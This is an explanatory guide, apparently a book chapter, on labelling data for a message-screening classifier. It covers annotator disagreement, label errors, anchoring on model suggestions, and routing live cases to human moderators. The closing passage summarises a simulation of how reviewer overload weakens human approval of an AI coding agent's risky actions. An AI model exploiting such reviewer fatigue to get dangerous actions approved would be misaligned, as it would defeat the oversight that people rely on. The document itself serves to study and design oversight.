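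Developers usually train the reward model, which steers the chatbot, on the answer most annotators chose. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models then favour one answer about as strongly when annotators are split as when they agree. If three of four annotators like short answers, the chatbot learns to write short answers for everyone.

A model can agree with individual annotators more often than they agree with each other, so low agreement between annotators doesn't necessarily limit how well a model can do. If 80% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, two people agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picks the first answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* nevertheless treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for its model, which reaches 65.7%. Majority labels can also agree with others more often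 than individual labels do. In *Learning to summarize*, combining three annotators' choices raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

### Crowd workers who use language models

Some crowd workers have a chatbot do the task. The firm that hired them then pays human rates for a model's labels, and agreement between annotators may rise because several of them copied from the same model. If the aim was to learn what people find offensive, the labels are unsuitable even when they look sensible.

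The best measurement so far suggests that workers rarely use AI on their submissions on Prolific, a platform researchers use to recruit participants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 Prolific submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it on at least one submission, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be higher, since most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower, since the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

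The platform seems to matter a great deal. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 participants in total and estimated that under 10% of respondents on Prolific used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These figures are uncertain because they were inferred from signs such as pasted text, but the gap is too large for that uncertainty to explain. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the data.

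Crowd workers who use AI to answer are hard to catch. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed some that a model seemed to have written. They relied mostly on writing style and suspiciously fast work. Writing style can't reveal AI use in answers that workers select rather than write, and about half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Workers received payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

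A few workers cause most of the problem, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's quality across many tasks. Even honest crowd workers may be a poor choice for applying difficult rules. When 165 of them labelled political texts for *Observational Equivalence*, they agreed with the trained coders less than language models did.

### Wrong labels in training and test sets

Wrong labels are common even in datasets that researchers have relied on for years. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag items in ten popular test sets whose labels a trained model gave a low probability. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest sets, and confirmed that about half were mislabelled. This implies an average error rate of at least 3.3%, and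 at least 6% for ImageNet. The true rates are higher, because nobody checked the items the program didn't flag. Volkov and colleagues relabelled every ImageNet validation image and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class.

Even careful relabelling leaves some disagreement. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared Volkov and colleagues' labels with an earlier relabelling, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Simple pictures are easier to label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the most common label among about 50 human votes per image differed from the original for only 0.8% of images.

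A model can score highly by repeating annotators' mistakes. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, a perfect classifier would score about 89.5%, and one that scores 98.8% must be repeating nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. A classifier can repeat them partly because about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

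When a class is rare, even a few careless errors can badly distort the measurement. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 1% of the 4,900 harmless messages in the firm's test set as harmful. The set now has 149 messages labeled "harmful", only 100 of which are harmful. A perfect classifier would appear to miss a third of the harmful messages. The same errors in the training data would teach the classifier that a third of harmful messages look like ordinary ones. More data can compensate for random errors in training, but Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors in their test sets were mostly systematic, and a model learns systematic errors as if they were correct labels.

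Label errors affect comparisons between models less than they affect the scores. Correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues tested. But they warn that larger models reproduced systematic errors more than smaller ones did, so in a noisier dataset the model with the better score could be the worse one. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 191 errors among 8,552 pairs in a public test set of preferences between chatbot answers. Removing them raised one model's accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.2%. The audit examined only 450 suspicious pairs and used an AI model to confirm the errors, so it probably missed some.

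Labeling errors are concentrated among the items that models most often get wrong. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. On a test made only of such images, a model would score mostly by matching wrong labels. The firm can therefore find errors with little effort by rereading the messages for which its classifier predicts a different label with high confidence.

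### One right label or several

The pilot procedure assumes that each message has one right label, which discussion or a senior person can find. Munir, Mah and colleagues reject this assumption in *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers. They argue that majority voting discards the views of minorities as noise, and that poorly paid annotators learn to give the answer they think the client wants. Barbara Plank, a language technology researcher, argued in 2022 that disagreement carries information. Beck draws on her work to separate objective tasks, which aim at the true label, from subjective tasks, in which a model should learn how people differ.

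The case for a single label is strongest when someone has to act on a written rule. A firm that moderates messages, for example, must either remove a message or leave it up, and two people who send the same message should get the same treatment. The people who wrote the rule can also decide what it means. Several of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees thought some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed one label for the next stage of their work.

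Keeping every label is risky because it preserves mistakes as well as opinions. *NUTMEG* points out that methods for preserving annotators' different views often ignore carelessness and deliberate sabotage. It uses information about annotators' groups to separate systematic differences from errors. Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that some answers reflect no opinion at all. For example, the annotator who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 had no stable view for a model to learn.

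Adjudicating disagreements between annotators is better for matters of fact, such as the total on an invoice, and for questions about what a rule requires, such as whether a message breaks the firm's rule against threats. For questions about offence, tone or taste, the spread of labels is worth keeping once the firm has removed careless work. If the firm asks whether recipients would feel threatened by a message, and three of five annotators say yes, it can train the classifier on a label of 0.6 instead of 1. The classifier's score then estimates the share of people who would feel threatened, and the threshold sets how large that share must be before the firm acts. Majority voting fixes that share at one half.

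The firm can postpone part of this choice by storing each annotator's label, because it can calculate a majority later but can't recover individual labels from a stored majority.

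## Deciding whether annotators should see the model's answer

Agreement between annotators is evidence of clear rules only if they worked independently. With pre-annotation, they may agree because they all accepted the model's suggestion. Teams accept this risk because correcting a label can be much quicker than choosing one. Once the message-screening firm has a first classifier, it could show annotators the classifier's labels as suggestions for the remaining messages.

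### How much time suggestions save

Pre-annotation saves the most time when each item needs many small labels. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two people mark the part of speech of every word in English sentences. Working from plain text, they took about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes for ten sentences. When they corrected the output of a program that got 96.4% of words right, both took about 2.5 minutes. A program trained on 50 labelled sentences got 81.6% right but saved about as much time. Only the output of the weakest program, which got 66.5% right, took significantly longer to correct.

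Fort and Sagot's explanation is that annotators have to read every sentence however good the suggestions are, while correction time grows with the number of errors. Once errors are fairly rare, reading takes most of the time and a better program hardly helps. By the same reasoning, suggestions would save the firm's annotators very little time. They read a message and click one of two buttons, and a suggestion removes only the click. They could go much faster only by reading less carefully.

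Other projects with many labels per item have also saved time. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that annotators who corrected a program's grammatical analysis of sentences worked faster and more consistently than those who started from nothing, with no loss of quality. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, annotators searched 2,100 pathology reports for details that could identify patients. Suggestions sped them up and made little difference to quality, though the team first had to spend time adapting its tool to Australian data. But Fort and Sagot also cite two studies, on labelling the meaning of sentences and the parts of dictionary definitions, that found no clear saving.

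### Why people accept wrong suggestions

Survey organisations had a similar problem long before language models. Coders turn people's free-text answers, such as job descriptions, into standard codes, and a second person checks the codes. In dependent verification, the checker can see the first coder's choice, and tends to miss errors as a result. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) looked for psychological causes in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, and Beck and colleagues applied the resulting four principles to AI suggestions. People avoid mental effort, and agreeing takes less of it than working out an answer. They use shortcuts, such as judging a whole series by the first few suggestions. They are less critical of a source they like or trust. They also expect a system's output to follow some logic, so they give a wrong suggestion the benefit of the doubt.

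Anchoring can affect annotators who are making an effort, too. Someone with a blank form has to ask what the label should be, while someone looking at a suggestion may ask only whether it is clearly wrong. If two labels are defensible, the suggested one wins. (Reviewers of live decisions are prone to the same bias, with more immediate consequences.)

Suggestions also change the kind of mistakes people make. Without them, the more accurate of Fort and Sagot's two annotators made scattered errors. With suggestions from the best program, this annotator tended to repeat one of the program's errors, labeling past participles as adjectives. A majority vote among three annotators removes most scattered errors but can't remove one that all three copied from the same suggestion.

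In Fort and Sagot's study, the effect of a program's suggestions on accuracy depended on the annotator. The weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1% with suggestions from the best program. The stronger annotator's fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with suggestions from the program that was 81.6% accurate, through mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators felt they concentrated less with suggestions, although they also thought they were more likely to overlook things without them. These figures come from two people and 25 sentences per program, so they illustrate the risk but are a poor measure of its size.

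### Labels with several defensible answers

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a much larger test on a subjective task. They had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations, mainly New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination. For the New York excerpts, workers could apply any of 20 labels, such as "family and friends" as a reason for getting vaccinated, and five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. One group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or answers already highlighted on the form.

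Workers took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time. Assisted workers felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task better. All the groups did about equally well on simple comprehension questions, so the assisted workers had not stopped reading.

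However, their labels became much closer to the model's. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the workers also chose, depending on how many of the five workers had to choose a label for it to count.

| | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No suggestions shown** | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| **Suggestions shown** | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |

Mentioning that the suggestions came from AI did not lower how helpful workers rated them. Highlighting the answers on the form produced the highest rate of unanimous agreement, 38%.

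A shift of this size can change the conclusions people draw. Without suggestions, workers found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, making data the rarest personal motive, but with a list of suggestions they found 19, tying it for second place. A health department could reasonably plan a campaign around either result.

The assisted labels may have been better. Remembering 20 labels is hard, and a suggestion may remind people of one they would have overlooked. Agreement among workers without suggestions was only low or moderate, so their labels are an unreliable standard. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows that suggestions change labels, but without an independent answer key it can't show which set is closer to the truth.

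*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), a small earlier study, found that a model's suggestions influence experts too. Four policy experts labelled paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India using 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Agreement with the model, measured by kappa, averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. Three of the experts sped up from an average of 96 words a minute to 225 (the fourth was interrupted). One of the three went from 87 to 330 words a minute, which is faster than most people read, while another only went from 110 to 130.

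These averages are imprecise because they come from four experts and four interviews. But on every interview, the experts agreed with the model more when they saw its suggestions, and each expert worked both with and without suggestions, which balanced out differences between people.

Suggestions can also stop people from looking for what the model missed. Before assigning topics, Choi and colleagues' experts drew up the list of topics. The two who worked alone ended up with 27 between them. The two who started from the model's list mostly merged and deleted its topics, and ended up with 12. When all four met to agree on a final list, they included five topics the model had missed and insisted on keeping "policing and surveillance", even though it took up only a small part of the interviews. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found a similar pattern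 among domain experts marking passages of text, who corrected the model's errors but took less initiative in adding their own labels.

### Which errors people catch

Beck and colleagues used a task with right answers, so they could count the errors that annotators missed. They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They analyzed only the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

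Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half and let more errors through, as the principle about saving effort predicts. The paper's abstract stresses only this result. But these workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% for them and 66% for the other half. The difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for age, time spent and other factors.

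More than half of the suggestions in that test were wrong, which is unusual. Suppose a model makes 1,000 suggestions and 100 are wrong. If requiring a correction raises the undercorrection rate by five percentage points and lowers the overcorrection rate by the same amount, 5 more errors stay in the data, but annotators leave 45 more right answers unchanged. With a fairly accurate model, making it take some extra effort to reject a suggestion may improve the labels. Beck and colleagues suggest that teams who want to avoid the effect altogether have one group judge the suggestions and another correct those it rejects.

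Workers caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for which figures count. Only 21% of workers correctly handled a table where the suggested figure was right but seeing why required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. These rates come from a handful of tables, so the exact figures would probably differ with other material. Human checks still seem to work well for copying errors and badly for misunderstandings that the checker shares with the model.

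Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than those who liked it, because they let fewer errors through. More than half the workers had not taken the survey, and they performed like the AI enthusiasts. But the sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, which would do more harm if nearly all the suggestions were right, so the firm should not necessarily hire only sceptics.

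Offering the most accurate tenth of workers a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 pay made no difference. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, or the workers may already have been doing their best. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, although the principle about shortcuts predicts that first impressions last.

### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

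Anchored labels do the most damage when a team uses them to test the model that made the suggestions, because the model's score rises every time an annotator accepts one of its mistakes.

The usual score in such tests is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the items the model flagged that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of the items in the class that the model flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean:

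F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the firm's test set contains 100 harmful messages, and its classifier flags 70 of them along with 30 harmless ones. Precision and recall are both 70%, so F1 is 0.70. If annotators see the classifier's verdicts while they label the test set and accept half of its mistakes, they mark 15 of the 30 flagged harmless messages as harmful and 15 of the 30 missed ones as harmless. The test set still has 100 messages labeled harmful, but the classifier's flags now match 85 of them, so F1 rises to 0.85 even though the classifier hasn't changed.

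Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect on their own labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The largest increase was on the label for health education and support from community organisations, where GPT-4 went from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's score did not change on "discussion of post-pandemic future", where it was already 0.81.

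Using suggestions from a different model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, it got 0.62, compared with 0.44 against people's labels, so the two models tended to make the same choices. An answer key influenced by one would probably inflate the other's score. In the firm's case, an answer key containing the old classifier's mistakes would also lower the score of any replacement that avoided them.

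### Earlier studies that found no harm

Many earlier studies were reassuring. In *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2013) had annotators mark medical terms in clinical trial announcements and found that pre-annotation saved time without visibly harming the labels.

Beck and colleagues object that such studies, including that one, often judge quality by agreement between annotators, which shared suggestions can raise even when they are wrong. This effect can be strong. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, the share of suggested labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) also reports that experts agreed less when each got suggestions from a personally tailored model than when all got them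 from the same model, which hints at the same effect.

The objection does not undermine all the favourable evidence. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students with suggestions were more accurate and more consistent, and they corrected many of the model's errors. In 99 cases they changed "comment" to "unrelated". The experts in the 2019 study accepted only a little over half of the suggestions, and their overall mix of labels was almost the same as that of a group without suggestions. They were probably harder to sway because they could see that their model was mediocre.

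Fort and Sagot cite a 1993 study by Marcus and colleagues in which people who tagged parts of speech by hand took twice as long as people correcting a program's tags, disagreed twice as often, and made about 50% more errors against a reference. Parts of speech follow fairly firm conventions, so a suggestion can remind an annotator of the right answer, but an excerpt about vaccination may have no single right answer.

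### Ways to reduce the pull

The most direct remedy is to have annotators label first and show them the model's answer afterwards. Survey organisations call this independent verification. Lyberg and colleagues note that it leaves fewer errors undetected but is more expensive, harder to organise and not free of errors. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used a version of it at Duolingo, a language-learning company, to label what short sentences reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent. Annotators judged each sentence before anyone considered a model's answer, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the two differed. They chose this order because of Choi and Schroeder's results, but did not test whether it produced better labels.

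For the firm's test set of 5,000 messages, the second look would add 10 hours to the 250 hours of labelling if the classifier disagreed with the annotators on 4% of messages and an expert spent three minutes on each disagreement. But if the expert rereads only those messages, every label that changes will move toward the classifier's answer. Gao and colleagues limited this by keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it, and by checking some labels at random. The firm could also hide which of the two labels came from the classifier.

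A less laborious option is to show annotators the model's suggestions for most of the data and have them label a sample without suggestions. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists extract data from 893 pathology reports by editing a language model's drafts, and used the resulting labels to score their system. To check for bias, the pathologists also labelled 196 of the reports without drafts. Kappa differed by only 0.015 on average between the two methods, and the researchers concluded that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

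This is encouraging, but agreement between the pathologists is an indirect test. They could agree equally often in both cases and still have moved toward the model. They also labelled the same reports twice, so they may have remembered some of their answers. More informative tests would be to compare how often their labels matched the model's draft when they saw it and when they didn't, and to score the model on the 196 blind reports alone.

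The firm could do this with a small trial, hiding the classifier's verdict on a random half of 1,000 messages and recording how long annotators took and how often they matched the classifier. If they matched it on 97% of messages with the verdict showing and 92% without, the verdicts would be changing about one label in twenty. An expert could then check a sample of the extra matches to see whether the changes were improvements.

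Marking the parts of a suggestion that the model is unsure about has the best experimental support. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 120 people correct the boxes that a program had drawn around objects in driving scenes. For half of them, the edges of each box ranged from blue, where the program was confident, to red, where it was not. The colours reduced the average time per image from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds and raised accuracy from 88.3% to 89.0%. Accuracy was the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes, divided by the total area they covered. The program alone scored 86.9%. People without colours often adjusted boxes that were already well placed and left the doubtful ones alone.

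The gains were small, and some shrank below statistical significance in stricter analyses, though they held up better on difficult images. The method also depends on the model's confidence being lower where it is likely to be wrong. People who saw the colours were less likely to edit high-confidence boxes, so they would probably miss more of the mistakes in them, which uncertainty sampling also tends to miss.

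A general warning about the model is less useful because it doesn't tell annotators where to look. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation*, Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) told 29 people that a model had a poor record. The participants changed the model's ratings of how attentive students looked, even though those ratings were accurate.

### When suggestions are worth using

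Suggestions are worth using when checking a label is much faster than producing one and errors are easy to see. Marking every word in a sentence and copying figures from a table both qualify, provided the model is right often enough. In Fort and Sagot's test, suggestions started to save time when the model was right on somewhere between 66.5% and 81.6% of words, but the stronger annotator still lost accuracy at 81.6%.

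Showing annotators the model's answer is a poor choice when the labels are meant to show what people think, because that answer will influence the labels. It is also risky when the rules are hard to apply, since annotators in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed about two-thirds of the errors that they needed to know the rules to catch. In either case, it may save little time. Labels for a test set should always come from people who have not seen the model's answer.

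The firm's yes-or-no labels are therefore better made without showing annotators the model's answer. If the firm later asks annotators to mark the exact words that make a message threatening, the model's suggestions would save them real work on the training messages. Annotators should then reread each message for threats the model left unmarked, because they are most likely to miss those.

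## Choosing which live cases go to a human reviewer

Once the message-screening firm has trained and tested its classifier, it has to decide which of each day's 10,000 messages a moderator should read. If its moderators have 650 minutes a day between them and each message takes a minute, they can read 650.

### Ways to split the cases

The simplest rule is to review everything, which needs no scores but a lot of people. Reading all 10,000 messages would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time moderators. Organisations do this where volumes are manageable and mistakes are serious. European breast-screening programmes, for example, normally have two radiologists read every scan.

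A second rule is to review every case that scores above a threshold. The scores only have to rank cases well for this to work. The firm can count how many harmful and harmless messages in its random test set score above each possible threshold, and choose one that sends moderators no more messages than they can review.

The firm could instead have moderators read only the messages the classifier is unsure about, as in active learning. A program might remove messages that score above 0.9, deliver those below 0.3, and send the rest to a person. This spares moderators from confirming obvious fraud, but it requires calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the messages scored near 0.9 are harmful. If only 60% are, automatic removal deletes four harmless messages for every six harmful ones in that range.

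To check calibration, the firm can sort its test messages into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of its messages that are harmful. A classifier trained on messages chosen by active learning will often fail this check, because harmful messages were much more common in its training data than in real traffic. Engineers can usually correct this by rescaling the scores to fit the random test set.

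Calibrated scores also allow the firm to calculate a threshold from the costs of mistakes. If a message has a probability *p* of being harmful, delivering it unread costs *p* × (cost of a miss) on average, and sending it to a moderator wastes (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless review). Review is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, which happens when

*p* > cost of a needless review / (cost of a miss + cost of a needless review)

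If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for review is 1/51, or about 0.02. The formula assumes that the moderator is always right and always has time for one more message.

Learning to defer replaces the fixed threshold with a trained rule. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes it as a system that either makes a prediction or delegates the decision to a human expert. A simple version estimates how likely the model and each reviewer are to judge a case correctly, and assigns the case to the one with the highest estimate. If the classifier often misjudges insults between football fans and one moderator rarely does, that moderator gets those messages. The firm therefore needs to measure each moderator's accuracy on each kind of message, which takes many decisions on messages whose correct labels it already knows.

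*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested such a rule on small photographs in ten classes. Its three artificial experts were made from real people's labels, with errors added so that each was reliable on only four classes. The rule chose substantially more accurate experts than a simple alternative that sent an image to a random expert whenever the classifier was less than 50% confident. Real moderators' strengths are probably less sharply divided, so the firm would likely see a smaller gain.

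Live use creates two further problems. The system gets human feedback only on the cases it defers to reviewers, so it learns little about the others. Reviewers also have limited time, so each deferral delays other cases when the queue is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes both problems in its model, whereas standard versions of learning to defer train the deferral rule on a fixed set of labelled cases.

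### Errors the model makes with confidence

Any rule that relies on the classifier's score can miss the classifier's most confident errors. If a romance scam scores 0.01, a threshold or an uncertainty rule would send it out unread, and active learning would also pass over it. A learned rule does no better unless people have already labelled enough scams to show that the classifier is bad at catching them.

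Even when a classifier's scores are calibrated, some errors go unreviewed if reviewers see only uncertain cases. If one in 100 messages scored 0.01 is harmful, that score is calibrated, but the harmful message still reaches its target. Calibration is an average over all messages with the same score, so it can also hide a type of message that the classifier nearly always gets wrong. If removal is automatic, a harmless message scored 0.99 disappears without review, and the firm learns of the mistake only if the sender complains.

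The firm can find some of these errors by having moderators read a random sample of unflagged messages. Suppose the classifier flags 160 of the 200 harmful messages and 490 harmless ones. The 9,350 unflagged messages then include 40 harmful ones, or about one in 234. Reading 100 unflagged messages a day would take 100 of the moderators' 650 minutes a day and uncover about 13 harmful messages a month. That is a poor way of removing harmful messages, but it can reveal a kind of abuse that the classifier doesn't recognise.

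### Matching the number of cases to the reviewers' time

The table compares two thresholds for the firm, with B lower than A. The figures are illustrative, and the catch rates (the share of flagged harmful messages that moderators recognise) are assumptions.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 160 | 190 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 490 | 1,960 |
| Total to review | 650 | 2,150 |
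| Time for each, with 650 minutes in all | 60 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Catch rate | 90% | 70% |
| **Harmful messages caught** | **144** | **133** |

Threshold B flags 30 more harmful messages than threshold A, but moderators catch 11 fewer. Under threshold A, the classifier misses 40 harmful messages and the moderators miss 16. Under threshold B, the classifier misses only 10, but the moderators miss 57.

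The number of harmful messages caught at any threshold is the number flagged multiplied by the share that moderators catch at the pace that threshold requires. Threshold B would be better if moderators could catch at least 76% of harmful messages in 18 seconds each, since 76% of 190 is 144. It would also be better if the firm hired enough people to spend a minute on each message. They would then catch about 171, but the work would take 36 hours a day instead of 11. The firm can estimate the catch rate by having moderators review messages with known labels at several speeds.

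The threshold affects how rare harmful messages are and how many decisions moderators make, as well as the time per message. About one in four messages in threshold A's queue is harmful, compared with one in eleven in threshold B's, where moderators have to make more than three times as many decisions. Researchers have studied the effects of rarity and of long periods of monitoring separately.

### People miss rare targets more often

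Most of the evidence that rarity matters comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people became very inaccurate when targets were rare. In later laboratory studies, miss rates rose from about 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

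Professionals at work also seem to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans they read in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in one session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during routine work and 12% in the session. In the session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work.

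The two settings differed in more than rarity, since the radiologists in the session knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues think people would, if anything, try harder with real patients, so motivation would be less likely to explain the gap.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items, but it had a large effect on the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. People became more reluctant to report targets, so they missed more of them and also raised fewer false alarms. Professionals were affected about as much as novices.

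The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which may mean that journals were more likely to publish striking results. The effect was also larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, and moderators rarely get such feedback.

Without feedback, people may make the opposite mistake. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time. As one category became rarer, participants began to put items in it that they would earlier have left out. Moderators' work is more like this sorting than like searching an image, so a long run of harmless messages could lead them to treat rude jokes as threats.

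The rarity of each kind of harmful message matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The firm's moderators may therefore spot common insults but often miss a rare kind of extortion, even if harmful messages as a whole are common in their queue.

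Adding known targets to the stream can help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce the low-prevalence effect in seven ways, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with known targets spread through the task, but the benefit depended on how often each kind of target appeared among them. To improve detection of extortion, the firm would have to include examples of it among the known targets.

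### How long people can keep watching

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied it in the 1940s to find out how long airborne radar operators should work. As Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one a second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Detection fell after the first half-hour (by about 10%, according to a National Academies account) and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break fully restored it.

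Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments in which some researchers found that people became worse at telling signals from other events, while others found that people only became more reluctant to report signals. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while, for instance while daydreaming. In Mackworth's experiments, interruptions and feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive did not.

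Some researchers doubt that the decline in vigilance matters much outside the laboratory. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that the decline comes mainly from artificial tasks, but points out that drivers of automated cars also become worse at detecting critical events over time.

The largest study of real work supports those who doubt that detection declines over a long session, at least for experts who control their own pace. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined how 360 specialists in England read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Their detection of cancer did not fall over as many as 200 women's scans without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. Over that stretch, their reading time fell from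 74 to 55 seconds a case, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Because readers could take a break when they felt tired, the study does not show what would have happened if they had been made to continue.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real work, with inconsistent results. One reported a decline among radar operators after 30 to 45 minutes, and another found none. A study of airport baggage screeners found no difference between 20-minute sessions and sessions of up to an hour with an optional break. In Norwegian breast screening, detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases.

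The evidence therefore gives the firm little reason to impose very short shifts, but more reason to let moderators set their own pace and take breaks. Threshold B would take away their control of the pace and require them to work more than three times as fast. The English specialists did not miss more cancers when they sped up, but they sped up by only a quarter.

### Too many alerts

Alert overload happens when a system sends people so many warnings that they stop giving each one proper attention. For example, prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Many of these don't matter for the patient concerned, and the few that do look much like the rest, so doctors may start to dismiss warnings without reading them.

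In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect for a person who approves an AI coding agent's actions. An AI model gave each of 125 actions a risk score, and a threshold determined which ones went to the simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of reviews reached a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions should go to the reviewer.

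| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

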